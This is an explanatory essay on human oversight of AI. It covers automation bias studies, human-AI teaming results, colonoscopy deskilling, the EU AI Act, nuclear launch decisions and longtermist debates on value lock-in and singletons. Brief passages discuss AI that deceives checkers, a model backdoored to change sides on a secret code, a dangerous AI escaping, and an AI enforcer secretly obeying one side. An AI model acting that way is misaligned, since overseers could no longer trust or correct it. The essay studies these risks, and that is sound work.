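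Warning people about AI's mistakes may not be enough either. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong advice. The trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. In another experiment, bad advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI. The weakness may therefore be in how people take advice from any source.

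Researchers on "scalable oversight" look for ways people can check an AI that knows more than they do. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple methods in *Confirmation bias*. They told participants that an AI was usually but not always right, and asked them difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They got about 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the AI. They would have done better by accepting whatever the AI said. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. This didn't improve their accuracy overall, but it helped on the questions the AI got wrong.

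The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers worked on 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question after seeing the AI's answer. Those who saw only the answer scored 74%, and those who also saw AI-written suggestions about what to check scored 73%. A comparison group of ten people who researched without any AI also scored 73%, and two of them outscored all 106 freelancers. Research also made the freelancers more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, apparently because they found support for some of its claims and then trusted the rest.

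The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are very weak by today's standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Many of the people who corrected the AI in the first study did so by getting it to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues point out that this won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes people can check an AI's arguments about its own safety.

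### People and AI as a team

These results fit the broader pattern found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

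How well a human and an AI performed as a team depended heavily on which of them was better alone. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the team beat its stronger member by 0.46 when that was the human and fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the team 69%. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, AI alone 73% and the team 90%. People who know a subject well can probably tell when to ignore the AI.

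The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly involved older kinds of AI. The same researchers have now repeated the exercise for generative AI, the kind that writes text and makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did 0.53 better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than the better of the two in the 171 comparisons that also tested AI by itself. The agents did nearly all the work, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. (This is itself a case of people overseeing AI by sampling its results.)

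Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Telling people whether their answers were right may also help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 results and found somewhat better teamwork in experiments that gave this feedback. Explanations from the AI were associated with good teamwork when people also got feedback, and with poor teamwork when they didn't. Both findings are correlations across different experiments, so other differences between the experiments might explain them.

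A human overseer can still be worth having when the AI is better at the task. These experiments measure average performance, but overseers are often there to prevent rare disasters. Suppose an overseer wrongly overrules 40 good decisions a year, at a cost of $1,000 each, but has a one in ten chance each year of preventing an accident that would cost $10 million. The overseer makes the average decision worse but still saves an expected $960,000 a year. However, rare disasters are also what Bainbridge's bored, unpractised operator is worst at catching.

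### Do doctors lose their skills?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used examinations of real patients to test whether doctors lost skill after working with AI. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination, then switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 examinations.

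Before they started using AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they did not assign doctors to use AI at random, and three months is a short time, so a change in the mix of patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of it.

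A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
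|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have done worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that this effect might wear off once they stop using it. If so, the doctors may have fallen out of the habit of searching carefully rather than lost the ability. They might then recover if their hospital gave up AI permanently, but perhaps not in time if its system failed during a working day.

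Patients may still be better off overall. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's detection rate rose by 8.1 points in examinations with AI and fell by 6 points in those without it, its patients would benefit on average as long as doctors used AI in more than about 43% of examinations.

### Where people and AI did well

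The most encouraging result comes from a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the trial, AI scored each scan for risk so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the riskiest. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice, and did 44% less reading. Women in the AI group were no more likely to have a cancer that the readers missed and that appeared before the next screening.

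GPT-4 was much less help with open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use it scored 76% on difficult written cases, and those who couldn't scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that the type of task may explain the difference. A radiologist can judge a spot that the software has marked fairly quickly, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The Swedish trial also used the software to direct the radiologists' attention to where it was most needed.

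The Swedish trial is strong evidence that AI can help radiologists. But it had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so we can't use it to measure how much the radiologists improved on the AI.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The rule was due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

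In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Requiring oversight may then do harm by reassuring the public about a flawed system that officials might otherwise have had to abandon. When something goes wrong, the clerk who approved the decision is blamed instead of the people who chose the system. Green would make public bodies show that an algorithm is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before they may use it.

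The AI Act partly addresses his concern. It requires effective oversight, not just the presence of a person, and has separate rules on accuracy and risk management. But knowing about automation bias didn't protect the 44 trained doctors, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules are usually written without considering whether a real person could meet their demands for every decision. Green's test seems better because it would require evidence about the actual overseers, which the sepsis program would probably have failed to provide.

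The Act doesn't apply to military AI, where an overseer's mistake could kill the most people.

### Who decides to use nuclear weapons

In September 2024, a declaration at a summit on military AI in Seoul called for human control over all actions concerning nuclear weapons. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that the declaration was not binding and that China did not sign it. Two months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024).

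Little has followed the statement in public. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes it as the main achievement of US-China talks that otherwise produced modest results. The statement isn't binding, as Wilson (2024) noted in *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*, and it gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing. More than a year later, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Biden's former national security adviser Jake Sullivan was still urging the two governments to discuss the dangers. When the military AI summit met again in Spain in February 2026, neither the United States nor China signed its declaration.

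The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons. A government could keep to it while using AI to interpret the satellite images, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take much less. After officers had confirmed the warning and briefed the president, there might be less than ten minutes left to decide.

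On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether to believe a new satellite system that reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, he didn't fully trust the system, and ground radar, a separate source of evidence, had not confirmed the launch. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missiles.

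A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that evidence can matter. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, and an AI warning system detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When it sounds the alarm, the chance of a real attack is only about 1%. Now suppose a separate radar would detect 90% of real attacks and confirm 1% of false alarms. If the radar also reports missiles, the chance of a real attack rises to about 47%. If it reports nothing, the chance falls to 0.1%.

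This works only if the two systems make their mistakes independently. If the same AI interprets both the satellite and the radar data, one error may produce both reports, which would then seem to confirm each other. In eight minutes, the president could do little except accept or reject the AI's conclusion.

Even a poorly informed human decision may greatly reduce the risk of accidental war. Suppose a country gets one false alarm every ten years. If the system launched missiles automatically, the risk of an accidental war would be 10% a year. If leaders rejected 90% of the false alarms, it would be 1%, and if they rejected 99%, it would be 0.1%. Over a century, a 1% annual risk becomes a 63% chance of accidental war, and a 0.1% annual risk becomes a 10% chance. Biden and Xi's promise could prevent automatic launches, but it can't ensure that a leader has good enough evidence to reject a false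 alarm.

More time would help leaders judge whether a warning of a missile attack is real. Leaders whose submarines could survive a first strike and retaliate later don't have to respond before the missiles land, so they can wait for better evidence. AI may also help by finding faults in a warning system, as long as a separate team checks its conclusions.

### Keeping overseers alert and in practice

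Several of the many remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose add deliberate friction. For example, an overseer might have to record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, or say what evidence would change that judgement. The computer scientist Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such measures with 199 people in 2021. They found that friction reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. A company that lets its customers choose the design will therefore tend to remove the friction.

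Another approach is to ask overseers for fewer decisions. Someone who spends two hours a day on approvals has about seven seconds per request if there are 1,000 requests, but six minutes if there are 20. The agent could carry out harmless actions on its own, ask for approval only when the consequences are serious, and present related actions together. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions are harmless, and if they mistakenly include a dangerous one, the agent would take it without anyone reviewing it.

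Managers can also plant errors to find out whether overseers are paying attention. This would probably help with rare dangers, because people miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports already insert pictures of fake weapons into luggage scans, which makes threats seem less rare and shows which screeners miss them.

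Testing overseers with planted errors would be much riskier in a nuclear command centre. In November 1979, American warning screens showed what looked like a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found no sign of an attack. Drills in these centres need to run on separate equipment.

Breaks and rotation are meant to limit fatigue, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention supports using them. Rotation also brings in people who haven't just approved a long run of the AI's suggestions. Mitchell and colleagues would also make sure that overseers aren't rewarded for getting work through quickly. They would track whether overseers approve suggestions faster as they tire, but they acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it.

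The evidence that practising without AI preserves people's skills is mixed. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI after it arrived, yet their detection rate fell. Regular practice may not be enough if nobody tells people what they missed. It also matters what they practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014 and found that they could still handle the controls well, even though they seldom flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

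Those are the skills an overseer needs most. A city that relied on AI to detect outbreaks could run regular exercises in which its health officials interpreted raw samples, looked for a fault planted in the data, decided whether to close the airport, and then learned how well they had done. The city would have to pay for these exercises every year, even in years when the AI made no serious mistake.

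## Which decisions do longtermists think people should keep?

Regular exercises would keep the city's health officials ready to overrule the AI, but they would need to do so less often as the AI improved. Whether they should still keep the decision depends on why people value control.

### Two reasons to keep a decision

The usual reason for keeping people in control is that they can then correct mistakes. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defend democracy partly for this reason. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to matter more in the far future, when people will be less sure which policies work and a dictator might live for a very long time.

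Control may also matter in itself. Many citizens would still want to govern themselves even if they knew that a foreign governor would run their country slightly better. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people's own way of living is best for them because it is their own, even if a better one exists. Krook's comparison with a conservatorship relies on the same intuition.

The two reasons behave differently as AI improves. Suppose an AI gets a fraction *e* of its decisions wrong, and each uncorrected mistake costs 100. Human reviewers catch half of the mistakes but also block 5% of the good decisions, at a cost of 10 each. If *V* is whatever control is worth in itself, the value of review per decision is

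50*e* − 0.5(1 − *e*) + *V*.

Leaving *V* aside, review is worth about 4.6 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and almost nothing when it is wrong 1% of the time. At 0.1%, it does about 0.45 more harm than good. *V* is the same at every error rate, but it can be outweighed if it is small enough. For example, if *V* were 0.2, review would no longer be worthwhile at 0.1%.

The first reason weakens more slowly when mistakes are very harmful, as with the overseer who was worth having because of one rare accident. People also need to know how often the AI is wrong, which is hard to find out when nobody can check its answers.

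*V* is probably larger for some decisions than for others. Few people would mind if an AI chose which protein goes into a vaccine, but many would mind if it chose whether their country went to war. The benefit to each person of humanity controlling its future is less clear, since each would have about one eight-billionth of the say. The value may come more from having an equal say and not being ruled by anyone else than from affecting the result.

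### Safety first, then a long reflection

Longtermists worry most about mistakes that nobody can correct. In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes three stages for humanity. Humanity would first reach "existential security", in which existential risk is low and stays low. It would then take time to work out what it really wants, which Ord calls the Long Reflection. It would pursue its full potential only after that.

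During the reflection, people would have to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before taking each bold step that might be irreversible. Ord's examples include redesigning human biology. He points out that people usually manage risk by trial and error, which doesn't work if they might not recover from the first error.

Ord suggests the reflection might take centuries or more, and the philosopher William MacAskill once said perhaps a million years. Even a million years would be a small part of the future that Bostrom described in *Astronomical Waste*.

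In remarks collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill argues for waiting because people today, like those in the past, probably hold some beliefs that later generations will find appalling. He says people should therefore keep their options open and try to learn more about ethics. A Roman philosopher who permanently fixed the world's values might well have included slavery among them.

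### How values could become permanent

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape only while it is hot. Rival schools of thought competed in ancient China until the Han dynasty adopted Confucianism, which then remained the leading official doctrine for most of two thousand years. Confucianism eventually lost that position, but MacAskill fears that advanced AI could make a set of values last much longer.

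*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (Assadi, 2025) explains how a government that relied on AI systems to make and enforce its laws might keep the same values indefinitely. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems needn't age, and their owners can copy them. Error-correcting software could preserve a detailed record of the systems' aims, and if those aims drifted, someone could restore an earlier version.

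This danger would remain even if humanity were sure to survive. MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of essays, that people should pay more attention to how good the future is if they survive. He thinks the chance of surviving this century is above 80%, but expects a surviving civilisation to achieve less than 10% of what it could. If the figures were 80% and 10%, the future would have an expected value of 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, while making a surviving civilisation as good as possible would raise it to 80%. The second goal is probably much harder, as MacAskill accepts. The 10% is also a guess about both what is valuable and what will happen.

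In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a similar argument against Bostrom's maxipok rule. The rule makes most sense if nearly every future is either close to worthless or close to the best possible. If many futures lie in between, people can also affect the long term by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become permanent.

MacAskill's practical proposals mostly keep power divided. *How to make the future better* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests buying military AI from several suppliers, having several branches of government oversee it, and giving citizens superintelligent advisers to help them defend democracy. In a 2026 essay, he calls the aim "viatopia", a society well placed to steer itself towards a wonderful future, whatever that turns out to be. His formal definition requires an expected value at least half that of the best feasible outcome.

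Goldstein and Salib worry about that threshold. Suppose a well-meaning group could try to seize power with a 20% chance of success, and success would bring 50% of the best possible value. Keeping democracy would certainly bring 45%. The coup has an expected value of only 10%, but it offers the only chance of reaching viatopia. The example is a stronger argument against MacAskill's definition than against his politics, because his proposals would make such a coup harder.

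Goldstein and Salib also doubt that permanent lock-in is as likely as longtermists fear. The best-known technical argument for it assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power over the whole world, which no institution has ever had. Goldstein and Salib think elections, rights and the separation of powers help prevent any institution from gaining that power. That is a good reason to protect these safeguards, but they have never had to restrain a government whose soldiers and officials were all machines.

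### Who would enforce the wait?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would itself be dangerous. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he points out that small choices by millions of people often add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be enormously expensive to undo. For example, nobody chose to rebuild cities permanently around cars, but switching everyone back would now be very hard.

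Preventing such changes for centuries would take far more control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson says that whoever exercised this control would deserve the name "world government". People might also grow used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it forever, causing the lock-in that the reflection was meant to prevent.

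Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, adds that reaching safety might itself take irreversible political change, such as setting up a global government. Economic growth is another difficulty, because at 3% a year the world economy would be more than 350 times as large after 200 years, and it is hard to see how society could grow that much without changing irreversibly. According to *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, holding back physical progress could also make people worse at reasoning and slow the moral progress that the pause was meant to allow.

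In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, one reader suggests that people could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another objects that this line is unclear, because with enough effort people could perhaps reverse anything except extinction. Others accept that a long reflection might be grim but think the likely alternatives are worse, such as AI destroying humanity or economic competition eroding everything people value.

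Ord guessed that humanity would be safer with only the international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. He didn't ask for a single world state, which he feared could become totalitarian or make bad values permanent. MacAskill doubts that a full long reflection will happen and treats it as an ideal to approximate. He also acknowledges a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to make some institutions, such as free speech, permanent to prevent a worse lock-in.

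Hanson's objection is convincing against a plan to stop society from changing, but weaker against a short list of forbidden acts. How much weaker depends on who could commit them. Launching a fleet to settle other stars would need a huge industry that everyone could see. But if anyone with a few computers could release an AI with unchangeable aims, enforcing even one rule might require watching everybody.

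A reflection lasting many centuries might also finish too late. One reader in the forum discussion expects people to settle what happens with advanced AI within a century or two. Another argues that wiser descendants could see launching a superintelligence with humanity's values as of 2025 as an existential catastrophe in itself. If so, the most important decision would be whether to let later generations change its aims.

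### Trusting AI with government and security

Carl Shulman, a researcher known for his detailed accounts of how superhuman AI might change society, expects people to rely on such AI for much of the work of government. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI (Part 2)*, an interview from Wiblin and Harris (2024), he uses the Covid pandemic to show where trustworthy AI advice might have helped. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. If their superiors had trusted the same AI, an official could have followed its advice without being blamed for causing a panic.

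The same protection would have helped politicians in other countries. Governments that paid for vaccines before testing was complete risked looking foolish if the vaccines failed, so they spent much less than Shulman thinks they should have. He expects that if everyone knew what an honest AI had recommended, leaders who ignored it would look worse when things went wrong.

Most voters couldn't check whether an AI was honest. Shulman suggests that rival parties could each train a model to make accurate predictions, then examine its internal workings to find out what it treats as true. If the conservatives' and progressives' models gave the same answer, that would be a reason to believe it, just as agreement among scientists of different religions is a reason to believe their estimates of when dinosaurs lived. The agreement would be weaker evidence if both models had learned the same mistakes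 from the same data.

Competition may lead people to hand decisions to AI before any test persuades them to. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman expects AI to take over management under the same kind of pressure that the two insurance companies faced. If the law still requires a human to decide, he expects the human to "rubber stamp" whatever the AI recommends.

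Shulman applies similar reasoning to the army and the police. In a world with thousands of robots for every person, a country whose security forces gave up AI would be nearly disarmed. But if every robot obeyed the same general, that general could take over the country. In the second 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman therefore wants military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Political opponents would inspect its motives together, and a large majority would have to approve them.

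People would then give up the power to issue many individual orders but keep the power to write the rules, so the procedure for changing those rules would matter a great deal. Suppose ten parties vote on changes to the AI's aims, and each has a 90% chance of supporting a needed correction and a 20% chance of supporting a disguised power grab. If all ten had to agree, the correction would pass only 35% of the time. If seven were enough, the correction would pass about 99% of the time and the power grab would pass less than 0.1% of the time. This assumes that the parties decide independently, which they wouldn't if one of them could bribe or threaten the others.

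Shulman acknowledges that someone could train a model to behave well until it receives a secret code and then change sides, and that nobody can yet reliably rule this out. He suggests that rival states could inspect everything that goes into building a shared model, or each train their own copy from the same recipe. Until one of these methods works, a parliament that approved an army's motives couldn't be sure the army actually had them.

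### One decision-maker for the world

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) considers a more complete handover, to a "singleton". He defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major matters such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Its inhabitants could still live very differently from one another, as people do in a liberal democracy.

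A singleton could solve problems that independent states may be unable to solve, such as arms races, a wasteful scramble for the resources of space, and one country using a new technology to dominate the rest. Bostrom imagines a machine that people would hardly notice in daily life, because it would only enforce a few background conditions such as security. That might answer part of Hanson's objection, since people could have worldwide rules without a large bureaucracy. But somebody would still have to choose the conditions, and the machine would have to be powerful enough that nobody could defy it.

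The danger is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". When one state among many fails, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene or overtake it, and reformers can copy a country that works better. A singleton would have no neighbours, and Bostrom thought that effective surveillance might also make it permanently stable. The instrumental reason for human control is therefore strongest here, and people would need ways to correct the singleton from within.

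### Has humanity ever chosen its future?

Assadi questions whether people already have much control over their future. The world may be heading for what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes it in a direction almost nobody would have chosen.

His main example is agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but no group could have stopped the change, because people on different continents had no way to make agreements with each other.

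Assadi identifies three conditions that might let humanity choose. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted. States could coordinate closely without one, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, its probability is at least

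P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. If all three are 50%, the result is 12.5%. To get it below 1%, someone would have to be about 80% confident of each condition in turn.

However, Ord's example of societies declining to breed better humans suggests that people can sometimes refuse a technology. Many countries also restrict nuclear power, even though cheap energy would make them more competitive. Assadi replies that such freedom may be temporary. People today live far above subsistence, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every custom that puts a society at a disadvantage. If growth eventually stops, competition will have much longer to eliminate these customs.

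If Assadi is right that competition already determines some decisions, giving those decisions to an AI that enforces an agreement may increase people's control. But he also warns that a world government could become a global tyranny, and that preventing an evolutionary future may be very difficult. If competition has shaped most of history, a few people with a plan probably have less influence than they think.

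### Deciding what is worth doing

OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) write in *Built for broad benefit*, a statement on the company's website dated 8 June, that a key long-term role for people will be "deciding what is worth doing". They reject automating everything because it would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous", so they appeal to something like both reasons for control. They propose that people set the direction, make trade-offs and contribute their values, while AI helps them pursue their goals.

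Altman and Pachocki's view is closer to Shulman's than to Ord's, because they don't ask humanity to settle its values before taking irreversible steps. They expect AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. They also want an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, which would help keep Ord's choice open if governments created it in time.

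People can also appear to keep a decision about aims when an AI is really making it. A minister might tell an AI to "protect public health" and let it decide how much freedom to give up for each life saved. Altman and Pachocki want power widely distributed, but their statement doesn't explain how people would settle disagreements about what is worth doing, or how they could overrule OpenAI.

### Three decisions

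How much people should delegate to AI depends on whether they can reverse a mistake, how much harm a delay would do and how easily they can check the AI's work. These factors support very different levels of delegation for three decisions.

| Decision | Can people reverse it? | Is it urgent? | Can people check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a vaccine design | Mostly, if few people receive it at first | Yes, in a fast outbreak | Yes, with trials |
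| Enforcing an arms treaty | Sanctions, yes; a military strike, no | Sometimes | Partly |
| Fixing the values of a successor civilisation | No | Only if someone else may do it first | Hardly at all |

Suppose a final human review of the vaccine takes a week, each day of delay leads to 5,000 deaths, and a serious fault in the vaccine would kill 100,000 people. The delay would lead to 35,000 deaths, so the review is worthwhile only if it has more than a 35% chance of finding such a fault. If each day of delay leads to 50 deaths, any chance above 0.35% is enough. Officials could make the decision easier to reverse by vaccinating a small part of the population first.

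Longtermist arguments don't give people a strong reason to insist on judging a vaccine's design themselves, because a bad vaccine, though terrible, wouldn't lock in humanity's values. People should still decide beforehand how much risk to accept and who should face it first, because a trial can measure side effects but not whether the benefits justify them.

It is harder to say whether people should keep the decision to enforce the treaty. In the earlier model of two companies in a race, a penalty worth 2 points was enough to deter violations if inspectors caught more than half of them. If leaders are afraid to act and penalize only 60% of the violations that inspectors catch, inspectors must catch more than 83%. This is the kind of problem a singleton could solve, and automatic enforcement would remove it. But AI inspectors would raise false alarms, and a rival might forge the evidence.

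A reasonable compromise is to let AI impose penalties that people can undo, such as suspending chip deliveries, while both sides examine the evidence. People should decide whether to bomb a data centre. They might have to decide quickly if a dangerous AI were about to escape, so governments would need to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a strike. Shulman's safeguards matter too, because an AI enforcer that secretly obeyed one side would be worse than no treaty.

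People have the strongest case for keeping the third decision, and for not making it final. No trial can show that a civilisation's values are right, and nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. The instrumental reason for keeping this decision therefore remains strong even if AI becomes much better than people at science and forecasting. Anyone who values control in itself has another reason to keep it, since few decisions would matter more to how people live.

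Waiting is still risky. Suppose that choosing now has a 60% chance of a good result, and a century of reflection would raise it to 80%. Waiting is better only if the chance of losing the opportunity during that century is below 25%, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. An estimate of that chance has to include the risks that a rival fixes its own values first, that competition changes everyone's values during the wait, and that, as Hanson fears, whoever enforces the wait never gives up power.

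AI might shorten the wait by doing much of the reflecting. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that does the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour and reaches conclusions that most people find strange. Society could force everyone to obey it, or let it argue its case like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib doubt that it would persuade many people by arguing. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests caution about both options because people are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad they are. They might reject a correct conclusion or accept a wrong one that the AI argued well. If they leave their values open to amendment, they can at least change their minds later.
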